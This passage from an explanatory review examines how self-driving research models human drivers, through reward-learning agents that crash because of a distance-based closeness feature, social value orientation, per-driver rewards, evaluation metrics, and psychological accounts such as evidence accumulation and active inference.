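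The reward function has four of the original five features, leaving out the one for heading. It compares a driver's speed with the driver's desired speed instead of the speed limit. Desired speed is unknown for recorded drivers, so each driver's highest recorded speed is used instead. The closeness feature, a bell-shaped bump around the other car, has the same shape for every driver, and only the weights differ.

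The researchers fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change, as though each came from a different person. Levine and Koltun's likelihood failed in 2,302 cases, and the speed feature seems to be responsible. In 97% of the failures, the program's first step pointed strongly towards rewarding drivers for missing their desired speed. This did not happen in any of the 100 successful cases the researchers checked.

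The program also modelled drivers as setting their speed directly, which may have made this worse. A modelled driver travelling at 28 metres per second who wants to travel at 32 could reach that speed in a single frame. A real driver needs several seconds, and the program may wrongly treat this gradual acceleration as a lack of interest in going faster. Siebinga and colleagues suggest that forcing the speed weight to be negative might have prevented some failures, but they did not test this.

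### What the fitted drivers did

The remaining 3,279 sets of weights each produced an *agent*, a simulated driver that maximises its own learned reward. The researchers put each agent into the scene it had learned from, at the human driver's starting position, and let it drive for the length of the recording. They also gave it the exact future path of every neighbouring car, which they call a best case for the model.

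| Behaviour | Agents | Share of agents | Share of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 1,318 | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed in lane | 593 | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 0% |

The 40.2% excludes agents that changed lane and then hit something, because they count as collisions. If we include the failed fits, however, the method reproduced a lane change without a crash or road departure in only 24% of the 5,581 cases.

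Siebinga and colleagues then compared how agents and humans carried out the manoeuvre. *Time-to-collision* is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. A driver who is 25 metres behind another car and closing at 5 metres per second has a time-to-collision of five seconds. The researchers use the inverse, here 0.2 per second, which falls to zero when the gap stops shrinking.

Human drivers had a mean inverse time-to-collision of 0.19 per second as they crossed the lane marking, compared with 0.47 for the agents. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, these values correspond to gaps of about 26 and 11 metres. The agents also had a shorter *time gap*, the time a driver would need to cover the distance to the car ahead at their present speed. It averaged 0.85 seconds for the agents and 1.05 for the humans.

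Both differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the values vary so much between cases that the averages differ by only 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Many agents must therefore have kept margins in the human range.

Most of the agents that stayed in lane closed up on the car ahead and tailgated it, whereas human drivers let the gap grow and shrink around a preferred distance.

### How the wrong penalty leads to a crash

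None of the human drivers crashed, but agents trained on their behaviour did. Siebinga and colleagues examined a random selection of agents and traced many of the collisions to the shape of the closeness feature.

Suppose a driver is 30 metres behind a slow car, measured between the cars' centres, and is closing at 8 metres per second. In the left lane, a faster car is only 10 metres ahead but is pulling away. Moving left is sensible. But the closeness feature depends only on positions. If the bump has a standard deviation of 15 metres along the road, one of the two best settings in the researchers' trials, and we ignore a scaling constant, the closeness is

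$$e^{-\frac{1}{2}(30/15)^2} \approx 0.14 \quad\text{behind the slow car, and}\quad e^{-\frac{1}{2}(10/15)^2} \approx 0.80 \quad\text{behind the fast one.}$$

By this measure, the driver has moved from a safe place to a dangerous one. No other feature gives the driver a reason to change lanes within the next fifth of a second, which is the model's planning horizon. The program therefore cannot find weights that make the lane change attractive, and can only reduce the penalty for it by lowering the weight on closeness.

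The table shows the effect for a noisily rational driver with invented weights, assuming that driving on until the cars touch raises the closeness to 0.96 and that braking behind the slow car reduces the reward by 1 unit because of the lost speed.

| Weight on closeness | Probability of the recorded lane change | Penalty for driving into the slow car | Better choice in the right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
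| 5 | 3% | 4.1 | Brake |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.4 | Keep going |

The lower weight fits the recording far better. But an agent that always picks the highest reward still does not change lanes, because the reward for the left lane remains slightly lower than for the right. It stays behind the slow car and drives into it, because braking reduces its reward more than a collision does.

The same feature would probably cause mistimed lane changes if a designer chose the weights by hand, but it led to crashes when the weights were fitted to real driving. For comparison, *world.py*, a file in later simulator code from Sadigh's lab, sets the weight on closeness to other cars at −60, the largest in magnitude of its five main weights.

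Siebinga and colleagues recommend replacing the distance-based feature with one based on time-to-collision. In the example, the driver is closing on the slow car but not on the fast one, so the lane change would count as a move to safety, and fitting the model to the recording would raise the weight on avoiding collisions. This feature would not be enough alone, because a car two metres behind another at the same speed has an inverse time-to-collision of zero, which would register as no risk. Adding the time gap as a feature would cover that case.

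### How much the motorway test proves

The agents in Siebinga and colleagues' test planned only 0.2 seconds ahead. The test kept the original controller's five-step horizon but took the length of each step from the recordings, which have 25 frames per second. The code in *world.py* uses steps of 0.1 seconds. If the 2016 controller did too, its modelled driver planned half a second ahead.

How far ahead an agent looks matters because braking takes time to have an effect. At 6.63 m/s², the hardest the agents could brake, a car travels 0.13 metres less in 0.2 seconds, 0.83 metres less in half a second and 13 metres less in two seconds. An agent that looks only 0.2 seconds ahead has little reason to brake, because braking hardly changes its distance from another car in that time.

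A longer horizon might also partly compensate for the fault in the closeness feature. In the example, if the fast car pulls away at 2 metres per second, both cars will be 14 metres ahead after two seconds, and after that the left lane will have more room. A plan covering several seconds would include this and the speed lost by braking behind the slow car, so the lane change could make sense without a low weight on closeness. The researchers left longer horizons to later work. A horizon of half a second would still be too short to show most of this benefit.

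They also fitted the weights as if drivers controlled their speed directly, then tested agents that controlled their acceleration. They justified this by saying they aimed to learn the reward, not how people control a car. But Skalse and Abate showed that a reward learned under one set of dynamics may produce the wrong behaviour under another. The agents could also accelerate at up to 20 m/s², the highest value in the data. This is about twice the acceleration of gravity and far more than an ordinary car can achieve.

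If the surrounding cars followed their recorded paths, a car behind an agent would not brake when the agent slowed down, so some of the 875 collisions could be recorded cars running into agents.

Each agent learned from a single lane change, which may explain part of the mismatch. Siebinga and colleagues expect that more data would help only slightly, because they attribute the mismatch to the features rather than the weights.

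A controller would also use the model differently, correcting its prediction with the driver's real position at every step, whereas the agents drove uncorrected to the end of the recording. A model that crashes after eight seconds may be accurate for the first half second. The researchers did not connect their model to a controller and acknowledge that they cannot say which errors a controller could tolerate. If the model predicts that drivers will be more aggressive than they are, the car may become overcautious. If it fails to predict a lane change, the car may accelerate into the space the driver is moving into.

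The study is therefore strong evidence against a model that combines these features with this very short horizon. It does not rule out reward-based models in general, and Siebinga and colleagues say that a model with other features needs its own validation.

### Estimating how selfish a driver is

A driver who slows down to let someone merge may be giving up some of their own reward, which a purely selfish planner would never do. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, account for this with *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology of how people weigh their own rewards against those of others. They express it as an angle $\varphi$, and each driver maximises

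$$g = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{self} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{other}$$

At 0° the driver is selfish, at 45° both rewards count equally, and at 90° only the other driver's reward counts. At −45° the driver is competitive and gains from the other's loss.

Suppose a driver wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver. Yielding lowers the oncoming driver's reward by 1 unit, and driving on lowers the turning driver's reward by 3. The oncoming driver yields if $\cos\varphi < 3\sin\varphi$, which is true for angles above about 18°. So a fairly small concern for others is enough to change the prediction.

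The model also drops the assumption that the human always follows the car's lead. Schwarting and colleagues note that in many traffic situations it is unclear who leads, so they look for a Nash equilibrium instead. To compute it quickly, they replace each driver's optimisation with conditions that hold at a local optimum, and solve all the conditions together. The solution may therefore be only locally optimal, as in the 2016 controller.

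The car estimates another driver's orientation by trying several angles, predicting a path for each, and giving more weight to the angles whose predictions come closest to what the driver has done. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was uncertain until the two cars had to interact, then quickly approached the true value. After the merge it drifted away again, because a driver's concern for others has little effect on their driving when nobody is in the way.

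Schwarting and colleagues tested the model on 92 merges from NGSIM, a set of recordings from US Highway 101 in California. The table gives the mean squared error in predicted position, relative to a baseline in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Model | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Others as moving obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
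| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle updated during the merge | 0.753 |

The 25% improvement that Schwarting and colleagues report is the difference between the first and last rows. The game alone accounts for only 5 percentage points of it, so most of the improvement comes from fitting an angle to the driver. Because the errors are squared, a 25% reduction means that the root-mean-square distance between predicted and actual positions falls by only about 13%.

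It is less clear that the angle measures selfishness. In one recorded merge, the driver in the through lane appeared selfish at two seconds, more considerate at five, and selfish again once the other car had merged. A person's character does not change twice in a few seconds, so the angle may partly act as an adjustable number that compensates for whatever the reward function leaves out. For example, if the driver dropped back because traffic ahead was slowing, the estimated angle could make the driver appear considerate.

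The same caution applies to the finding that merging drivers are more competitive than those already in the lane (p < 0.002). A driver whose lane is about to end has to push in somewhere. Unless the reward function fully accounts for this urgency, the driver will seem to enjoy inconveniencing others. The angle can still improve predictions, but a car that used it to infer what a driver wants could be wrong.

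### A separate reward for each driver

Huang and colleagues also used the NGSIM recordings, but fitted a separate reward function for each driver. They used the candidate-path method described earlier, with about 30 paths for each scene.

Their model differs from the motorway agents in several ways that could prevent crashes. It looks five seconds ahead, 25 times as far as those agents do. It measures the risk from the cars in front and behind by time gap rather than distance. The researchers also fixed the weight on collisions at −10 instead of having the program learn it, because this made the model more accurate. With this weight, a path with the highest possible collision value is about 22,000 times less probable than an otherwise equal path without a collision. Because the weight is fixed, recordings of drivers squeezing into small gaps cannot reduce the model's penalty for crashing.

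The model also includes a candidate path's effect on other drivers. If the path cuts in front of another car, a simple car-following rule makes that car brake, and the braking counts as a separate feature in the driver's reward.

The researchers chose 100 drivers, half of whom changed lanes, and cut each drive into 50 pieces of five seconds. They fitted a reward to 35 pieces and tested it on the other 15. For each test, they took the model's three most probable paths and measured how far the closest one ended from the driver's real position.

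| Model | Mean error after five seconds |
|---|---|
| Separate reward for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One reward for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard rules for following and changing lanes | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

The comparison with the models in the last two rows is not quite fair, because they had only one attempt at each prediction while the reward-based models had three. The two reward-based models had the same number of attempts, so the 0.6-metre advantage of separate rewards is better evidence that drivers differ.

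However, the test data overlap with the training data. Each drive lasted only 50 to 70 seconds, so 50 five-second pieces can fit into it only if neighbouring pieces share most of their length. With a random split, nearly every test piece contains moments from the training data. This could favour the separate rewards, which were fitted to the same drive they were tested on. A fairer test would fit the reward to one trip and use it to predict another.

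The reward-based models also used the recorded future of the surrounding traffic, except where the driver's path would have disturbed it. When Huang and colleagues replaced these recordings with forecasts, the error rose to 2.32 metres with a separate reward for each driver and 2.72 metres with one shared reward. The advantage of separate rewards therefore fell from about 0.6 to 0.4 metres.

Leaving out the feature for other drivers' braking increased the error from 2.07 to 2.20 metres with separate rewards, and from 2.68 to 3.41 metres with the shared reward. Drivers seem to behave as if they want to avoid inconveniencing others, which fits the idea behind the courtesy term described earlier. When the researchers stopped simulating other drivers' reactions, the model fitted the training data better but predicted the test data worse.

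Fitting one driver's reward function took about 18 minutes on a desktop processor. A car that encounters an unfamiliar driver at a junction has no recordings of that driver and too little time to fit a reward function. The researchers suggest inferring the driver's reward function on the road, starting from a range of known driving styles. They see the method's main use as teaching a car to drive the way its owner likes.

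### What a position error can hide

These studies measured different things, so their results cannot be ranked against each other. Siebinga and colleagues count manoeuvres and then compare safety margins. Schwarting and colleagues average the squared distance between predicted and real positions. Huang and colleagues take the best of three predictions and measure only how far its endpoint is from the real one. Neither distance measure accounts for whether a predicted path passes through another car.

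Squared error can favour a model whose mistakes are more dangerous. If two cars are side by side with one metre between them, a model that places one car 1.2 metres too far towards the other predicts a collision, and its squared error is 1.44. Another model that places a car 5 metres too far back on an empty stretch of lane makes a harmless mistake, but its squared error is 25. The first model scores better, although a self-driving car relying on it might swerve or brake hard to avoid a collision that would not have happened.

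A prediction that nobody would carry out can have a lower average squared error than one that many drivers do carry out. In the earlier example of a driver passing an obstacle at zero, suppose that half of all drivers pass at −1 and half at 1. Predicting 1 every time gives a squared error of 0 for half of them and 4 for the others, an average of 2. Predicting 0 every time means that every driver hits the obstacle, but the squared error is always 1, so a designer who compared the two models by this measure would choose it.

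Taking the best of three predictions avoids this problem, because the model can list both sides of the obstacle. But a model that always lists staying in lane, moving left and moving right then gets credit whatever the driver does, even though a car using those predictions has to decide how much room to leave for each. The lanes in the NGSIM recordings are 3.66 metres wide, so we cannot tell from an average error of 2.07 metres how often the model predicted the wrong lane.

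Siebinga and colleagues first check whether the agent's manoeuvre is plausible, and examine safety margins only if it is. They say that their agents' crashes and road departures would have been hard to find with a single error measure. Their test is also limited, because it gives no credit for assigning sensible probabilities to several manoeuvres. An agent that always takes its best option fails if the human driver takes one that was nearly as good.

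### Learning to respond without a written reward

Many predictors use no reward function. Instead, engineers train a neural network on recorded traffic to predict where each vehicle will go next. They don't have to decide in advance what drivers care about, so a badly shaped closeness feature cannot distort the predictions. Huang and colleagues describe such networks as the dominant method for predicting motion, and say that they perform well but are less transparent and do worse in unfamiliar situations.

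A network trained on recorded traffic can still mispredict how drivers react. Suppose people merge mostly when the driver behind is already slowing down, so that braking follows 90% of recorded merges. The network may then predict a 90% chance of braking after a merge. If a self-driving car merged regardless of what the driver behind was doing, the true figure might be 50%. A reward function fitted to the same merges could be wrong in a similar way, but its designers can at least inspect its assumptions about the driver's reasons.

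Other systems learn from a reward without any human data. In *self-play*, an agent practises driving among copies of itself and learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward. GIGAFLOW (2025) trains driving agents this way. Like the optimal planner, they pursue a reward that designers wrote, but they learn their responses through practice rather than by solving an optimisation problem at each step.

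Self-play agents can learn to drive safely among copies of themselves without driving like people. At an unmarked junction, for instance, they might settle on letting the car from the left go first. This would prevent collisions among them just as well as the opposite rule, but it would fail in Germany, where the car from the right has priority. Agents that never crash into each other could therefore still predict people badly, and only a comparison with recorded drivers can reveal this.

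Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReWAM*, keep the idea of a best response but learn the responses from recordings. Their system is a *world action model*, a neural network that predicts how a traffic scene will develop and uses the prediction to choose the car's path. Earlier models of this kind treated other drivers as part of the scenery. ReWAM represents them as decision-makers who respond to the car, through a series of levels:

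$$\pi_i^{(k)} \in \text{BR}_i\big(\pi_{-i}^{(k-1)}\big)$$

Here $\pi_i^{(k)}$ is the policy of driver $i$ at level $k$, and $\text{BR}_i$ is the set of driver $i$'s best responses to the other drivers' policies at level $k-1$. At level 2, for example, the car responds to the other drivers' level-1 plans, and they respond to its level-1 plan. The process stops after a few levels, so the system does not have to find an equilibrium.

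Writing down a reward for real driving is difficult, so Ma and colleagues assume that recorded drivers were responding optimally to one another. They train the network to turn random noise into paths like the recorded ones, given the scene and the other drivers' plans from the level below. The network never computes a reward and would learn the same responses if the drivers were acting out of habit, so its success cannot show that people maximise anything.

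NAVSIM is a benchmark with about 12,000 scenes from recorded drives. It scores a planned path from 0 to 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a safe time-to-collision, comfort and progress. The ReWAM paper reports a score of 90.6 for ReWAM, compared with 89.1 for DriveLaW, the system ReWAM is built on, and 90.4 for the best earlier system listed in the paper.

The improvement over DriveLaW was largest in the 553 scenes with the most critical interactions, where a better model of other drivers should help most. The score there rose from 84.1 to 88.7. But the score also rose by 1.5 points in scenes without any interaction, more than in those with weak or medium interaction, so part of the improvement must have another cause. Comparing levels isolates the effect of responding better. Going from one level to four raised the overall score from 90.0 to 90.6, and a fifth level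 added nothing.

These scores measure the quality of the path ReWAM plans for its own car, not the accuracy of its predictions of other people. A planner can score well with inaccurate predictions if it leaves enough room. To find out whether ReWAM predicts drivers better than a reward-based model, researchers would have to compare its predicted responses with what the recorded drivers did, including their choice of manoeuvre and safety margins.

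### Learned rewards in carmakers' research

Carmakers can use a reward learned from people to decide how their own car should drive, without using it to predict anyone else. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) describes such a system from Volkswagen. Its planner generates a large set of possible paths and scores each by a weighted sum of features. Experts normally set the weights by hand, which is tedious. The researchers instead recorded a person driving a prototype and used inverse reinforcement learning to find weights that gave high scores to paths similar to the recorded drive.

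The learned weights reportedly did better than weights tuned by experts. A badly learned reward is less dangerous in a car's own planner than in its model of another driver, because the planner checks the chosen path against separate constraints. Too low a weight on comfort in the planner gives the passengers an unpleasant ride, but a car that learns too low a weight on collisions for the driver next to it will expect that driver to behave in ways no real driver would.

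Rosbach and colleagues recorded their data in static surroundings and switched off the software that recognises objects and predicts what other road users intend, so their results concern the car's own driving style, not its model of people. ReWAM, developed partly at the carmaker Leapmotor, does model other drivers, but it does so without a written reward and has so far been tested only on a benchmark. Neither system is evidence that a car on sale today predicts the drivers around it by maximising a reward on their behalf.

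## Psychological studies of how drivers decide

It is hard to infer how drivers decided from a record of who yielded to whom, because a simple habit can lead to the same choice as a careful comparison. To distinguish the two, psychologists measure how long decisions take and look for changes of mind after a driver has started to move. They also study which perceptual cues drivers respond to.

One of these cues is *looming*, the growth of another vehicle's image in the driver's eye. A car 1.8 metres wide and 30 metres ahead takes up about 0.06 radians of the driver's view. If the gap is closing at 5 metres per second, the image grows by 0.01 radians per second, and at 15 metres it grows four times as fast. Dividing the growth rate by the size of the image gives the inverse time-to-collision, about 0.17 per second at 30 metres. A driver can therefore sense how urgent a situation is without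 knowing the distance or the speed.

Drivers who rely on looming could still be optimising, since a planner also has to perceive the traffic somehow. The timing of their responses is better evidence of whether they optimise.

### Evidence accumulation

Many psychologists explain response times by *evidence accumulation*. A person keeps a noisy running tally of the evidence for and against an action, and decides when the tally reaches an upper or lower bound. In the most common version, the drift–diffusion model, the tally $x$ changes according to

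$$dx = v\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

where $v$, the drift, is the strength and direction of the evidence, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. Bounds that are further apart make decisions slower but more accurate, because the noise has more time to cancel out.

A model of braking may need only one bound, because it has to predict only when the driver acts. Suppose the evidence for braking starts at zero and grows steadily. One driver brakes when the current evidence reaches 1, and another when the accumulated total reaches 1.

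| Growth of evidence per second | Fixed threshold: brakes after | Accumulation: brakes after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 s | 2 s |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 1 s |

The two drivers behave alike when danger builds slowly, but the accumulating driver takes longer to react when danger builds quickly. A driver with a fixed reaction time would take the same time in both cases.

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Seven compare accumulation with a fixed threshold, and the findings of five are more consistent with accumulation. But only three of the five fitted both models to the same data. Two of the five analyse the same dataset, and the other three share an author. Two studies also found that, in recorded rear-end crashes and near-crashes, drivers' response times depended on how quickly looming or other surprising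 evidence built up. This is also consistent with accumulation, but neither study fitted an accumulation model to those observations.

This evidence mainly concerns timing. Bontje and colleagues find that accumulation models do not consistently predict behaviour better than other kinds of models. In one study, an ordinary regression predicted brake timing better. The reviewers also have a stake in the subject, as 23 of the 28 publications were written or co-written by at least one of them.

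### Turning left across traffic

Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula (2022), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, applied evidence accumulation to drivers' choice between turning left in front of an oncoming car and waiting for it to pass. Sixteen people drove through a simulated city with a first-person view and a steering wheel, making 120 left turns each. They had to stop at the line before each turn, and as soon as they did, an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 metres away, 4, 5 or 6 seconds from the junction. It kept a constant speed of between 15 and 37.5 metres per second, depending on the combination of distance and time.

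Drivers went ahead of the oncoming car in 47% of the 1,878 turns that the researchers analysed. They went more often when the car was further away in time or distance. Drivers who went took longer to press the accelerator when the time gap was larger, but distance had no detectable effect on their response time. The effect of the time gap is surprising because a larger gap makes going the easier choice, and people usually make easy choices faster.

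The researchers' model makes the drift depend on the oncoming car:

$$dx = \alpha\,(T + \beta d - \theta)\,dt + dW$$

$T$ is the time gap in seconds, $d$ the distance in metres, $\beta$ the weight on distance, and $\theta$ the level at which the evidence favours neither option. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the evidence affects the tally. If $\beta$ is 0.02 and $\theta$ is 7, a car 120 metres and 5 seconds away gives $5 + 2.4 - 7 = 0.4$, which favours going. Half a second later the car is 108 metres and 4.5 seconds away, which gives −0.34 and favours staying.

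The bounds also move closer together as the car approaches:

$$b = \pm\frac{b_0}{1 + e^{-k(T - \tau)}}$$

Here $b_0$ is the largest value of the bound, $\tau$ is the time gap at which the bound is half that value, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $k = 1$ and $\tau = 5$, the bound is 0.73 of its largest value at six seconds and 0.27 at four. A driver with a six-second gap therefore needs almost three times as much evidence to decide as one with a four-second gap, which can explain the longer response times.

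With eight parameters fitted to each driver, the model captured the response times of all sixteen drivers and the choices of most. Some drivers relied mainly on distance and others on time, and the model could represent both. The researchers also fitted the model to the group's average behaviour in eight of the nine conditions and used it to predict the ninth. These predictions were close, except for response times with the fastest car.

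*A cognitive process approach to modeling gap acceptance in overtaking* (2023) adds the driver's own speed to the model. Bontje and colleagues report that this model reproduced all the patterns in response times only if faster drivers began with a tally closer to the bound for overtaking.

### What the planner leaves unexplained

The left-turn choices alone are consistent with a reward-maximising driver. A noisily rational planner would go more often as the gap widened if its reward for going rose with the time gap and the distance.

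Even the effect of distance could plausibly come from a penalty for being close to other cars, measured in distance rather than time, like the one in the 2016 controller. Suppose two cars are both five seconds away, one at 90 metres and the other at 150. A driver who only wanted enough time to turn would treat them alike. Three seconds later, however, the first car is 36 metres away and the second 60, so a planner with this penalty would prefer to turn in front of the second car, although it is faster.

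The response times are a bigger problem for the planner. If it is given the oncoming car's position and constant speed, waiting adds no information and shrinks the gap, so it should either accelerate immediately or let the car pass. Designers could add a fixed reaction time, but this would be the same for every gap. A gradient search's running time would not work either, because it depends on the step size and starting point, which designers choose for convenience. Stopping the search early changes the predicted action but does not predict when a person will act.

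Changes of mind would also be evidence against modelling drivers as planners that know everything from the start, but they are hard to observe. Zgonnikov and colleagues estimate that drivers may have changed their minds in up to 15% of the trials they examined for this, accelerating and then stopping to let the car pass. They could not distinguish drivers who changed their minds from those who had already decided to wait and were just rolling forward.

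In *How Sure is the Driver?*, Bontje and colleagues asked drivers how confident they were in their left-turn decisions. They report that two accumulation models fitted the choices and response times equally well. The confidence ratings favoured a model with a single tally of evidence that keeps accumulating after the decision and could lead the driver to reverse it.

### Keeping a plan until the risk is too high

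A planner can also differ from a person in how often it replans. The 2016 controller recomputes the driver's best response at every time step. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) instead models drivers who keep to a plan until it seems too dangerous.

Their data came from nine pairs of people in a simulator with a view from above. Two roads joined into one, and each person could accelerate or brake but not steer. They approached the junction at about 10 metres per second on a collision course. The researchers told them to keep their initial speed but avoid crashing, and gave neither the right of way. Each pair merged ten times under each of eleven starting conditions, for 990 trials.

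*Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) describes an experiment in which people held roughly the same acceleration for a while, then switched to another, instead of adjusting their speed smoothly. This gave their speed graphs a triangular shape. The paper recommends building this stepwise control into new models.

In Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, an earlier version of the modelling paper, each driver plans a constant acceleration over six seconds that minimises the cost

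$$c = \sum_{t=0}^{T} (v_t - v_d)^2 + a_t^2$$

where $v_t$ is the driver's speed, $v_d$ the desired speed and $a_t$ the acceleration. The cost does not include collisions. The driver separately predicts where the other car might be, based on its position, its speed and its acceleration over the past four seconds, and estimates the probability of a collision under the current plan.

If this probability rises above an upper threshold, the driver looks for a new plan with an acceptable risk. If it stays below a lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver replans to return to normal driving. The driver also replans to hold the desired speed after reaching it.

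The thresholds differ between people. In the third pair, the upper threshold was 0.49 for the left driver and 0.63 for the right. If both saw a 55% risk of collision, only the left driver would act, ignoring small adjustments for who is ahead and who is faster. In the experiment, the left driver did most of the work of avoiding collisions. An observer who assumed reward maximisation might conclude that the right driver was selfish, but that driver may only have tolerated more risk.

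The simulated drivers collided in 29 of 990 trials and the human drivers in 28. The average gap at the merge point was 4.8 metres for the model and 4.5 for the human drivers. The model also reproduced how starting positions and speeds affected who merged first. Siebinga and colleagues had estimated the thresholds only from each person's change of speed in the first second of control, so the later gaps and the merging order are a fair test of those thresholds. But they chose ten other parameters by hand and tuned some of them to the data. The model also predicted the gaps for particular pairs poorly, and its drivers sometimes came to a complete stop after both had braked, which no human driver did.

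The model's drivers minimise a cost each time they replan, although the paper describes the model as one that "does not assume humans are rational". They differ from the planner in how often they replan and how they treat risk. A planner that uses a weighted sum of features will accept more danger for enough extra speed, whereas these drivers reject any new plan above the risk limit, however fast it is.

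The difference affects whether a driver will respond to a small movement by a self-driving car. If the car edges closer and raises the left driver's perceived risk from 40% to 48%, the driver does not respond. At 50%, the driver makes a new plan. As with the yes-or-no choices described earlier, the gradient that the 2016 controller uses would not indicate that the driver was about to brake.

The experiment was very different from ordinary traffic, because each participant knowingly merged with the same opponent 110 times. Siebinga and colleagues also did not fit a model of a continuously replanning driver to these trials, so the results do not show how much worse such a model would do.

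### Which behaviour needs more than reward

Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, came closer to a direct comparison by adding psychological mechanisms one at a time to a simple reward-based model. They simulated drivers and pedestrians at a crossing and checked whether the simulations showed five behaviours that earlier studies had found in real traffic.

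In every version of the model, people choose among small adjustments to their movement by estimating the reward each will bring. In the simplest version, they look half a second ahead, and the reward function favours progress and penalises effort, discomfort, breaking priority rules and being on a collision course. More complex versions add longer planning, noisy perception and a *theory of mind*, an estimate of what the other person intends to do.

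| Behaviour | Additions in the successful model |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian hesitates in front of a car that is yielding | None |
| Pedestrian starts crossing before the yielding car has stopped | None |
| Driver brakes harder than necessary to encourage the pedestrian to cross | Long-term reward and theory of mind |
| Driver speeds up to claim priority | Long-term reward and theory of mind |
| Pedestrian hesitates in front of a car that is not yielding | Noisy perception |

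The behaviours in the third and fourth rows require more planning than the simplest model includes. A driver who brakes early and hard has to predict that this will make crossing more attractive to the pedestrian. The 2016 controller uses this kind of prediction to choose the self-driving car's actions, but it models the human driver as only responding to the car. These results therefore support reward maximisation but contradict the assumption that people only respond to what others do.

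The hesitation in the last row also depends on reward. Suppose a pedestrian needs three seconds to cross and a car is 3.5 seconds away. Crossing safely is worth 1 unit and being hit is worth −10. A pedestrian who knows the time exactly expects to gain 1 unit by crossing. If the pedestrian thinks the car is equally likely to be 2.5 or 4.5 seconds away, crossing is worth −4.5 units on average. Slowing down is then the better choice, because being hit is much worse than crossing safely is good. Some versions without noise also produced this hesitation, because the pedestrian was unsure what the driver intended, but none of them could produce all the other behaviours.

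Models again needed accumulation to predict when pedestrians would cross. In a virtual-reality experiment with 60 participants and 7,200 trials, some people crossed early in front of a yielding car, others waited until it had almost stopped, and few crossed in between. Only model versions that combined accumulation with *Bayesian perception*, in which people merge each noisy observation with what they had already inferred, predicted these two peaks in crossing times. The simplest successful version also predicted who would go first in 1,280 encounters between 32 pairs of drivers and pedestrians, without being fitted to those encounters.

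The full model's drivers still claimed priority less forcefully than real ones, and under some settings the simulated people stopped and never moved again. Markkula and colleagues also acknowledge that a quite different explanation might fit the same data, in which people use rules of thumb that link what they see directly to what they do, without predicting the future. Such rules would have to be complicated to produce all these behaviours, but the experiments do not rule them out.

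### Drivers who seek information

A driver who cannot see everything may also act in order to see more, for example by moving out slightly to look past a parked van. The driver in the 2016 controller has no reason to do this, because that driver already knows where every car is. *Active inference*, a framework from computational neuroscience, includes such behaviour in the quantity that people optimise. A person chooses the course of action $\pi$ with the lowest *expected free energy*, which we can write as

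$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\ln p(o)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{information gain}]$$

Here $o$ is what the person will observe, and $p(o)$ is high for observations they prefer, such as a clear road at the desired speed. The information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the world.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone is standing behind the van. Driving straight on has an expected log preference of −1 and gives the driver no information, so $G = 1$. Moving out is slightly less comfortable, which lowers the expected log preference to −1.2, but it lets the driver see whether anyone is there. This removes 0.33 units of uncertainty, so $G = 1.2 - 0.33 = 0.87$, and the driver moves out.

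Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, apply this framework to driving past an object that blocks the view and to dividing one's gaze between the road and another task. They report that minimising expected free energy produces human-like behaviour in both cases.

Active inference drops the 2016 controller's assumption that the driver is all-knowing, but it extends the broader idea of a person as an optimiser. If we call $\ln p(o)$ the reward, minimising $G$ means maximising expected reward plus a bonus for information. Active inference gives this bonus to the human driver. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* gave a similar one to its self-driving car, so that the car would find out what kind of driver it was facing. A planner with uncertain perception might also look behind the van without such a bonus, because the best next action depends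 on whether someone is there. Evidence for the separate bonus would therefore have to come from drivers who seek information beyond what helps them drive.

A 2026 active inference model by Schumann and colleagues covers how drivers brake, steer and choose between the two to avoid a collision. It uses accumulation to determine when a driver abandons a plan that is no longer working. Bontje and colleagues report that without accumulation, the simulated drivers responded much faster than people. Including uncertainty in the objective was therefore not enough to reproduce human timing. The full model largely matched data from a new intersection scenario without retuning, although the researchers had set its original parameters by hand.

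According to the review, the self-driving taxi operator Waymo uses an accumulation-based model of how people avoid collisions as a benchmark for its automated driving system.

### Counting the cost of thinking

A defender of optimality can reply that these studies compare people with the wrong optimum. Computing the best action takes time and effort, and a driver with one second to react would choose badly by spending two seconds looking for the perfect response. *Resource-rational analysis*, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, therefore treats a shortcut as optimal if no other way of deciding would give a better result after accounting for the time and effort each takes.

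Treating drivers as optimal planners explains many of the findings surprisingly well, because accumulating evidence to a bound can itself be optimal. Statisticians proved in the 1940s that, when choosing between two hypotheses with evidence of constant average strength, a fixed bound reaches a given accuracy in the shortest average time. When there is a deadline to act, lowering the bound as it approaches can be better. This would account for the left-turn response times, since drivers with a larger time gap have longer to decide.

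It can also explain why drivers replan only intermittently. Suppose making a new plan takes a driver 0.5 units of effort, and the current plan is only 0.05 units worse than the best one. The driver should keep the current plan until the difference exceeds 0.5 units. A driver who replanned every twentieth of a second for six seconds would spend that effort 120 times.

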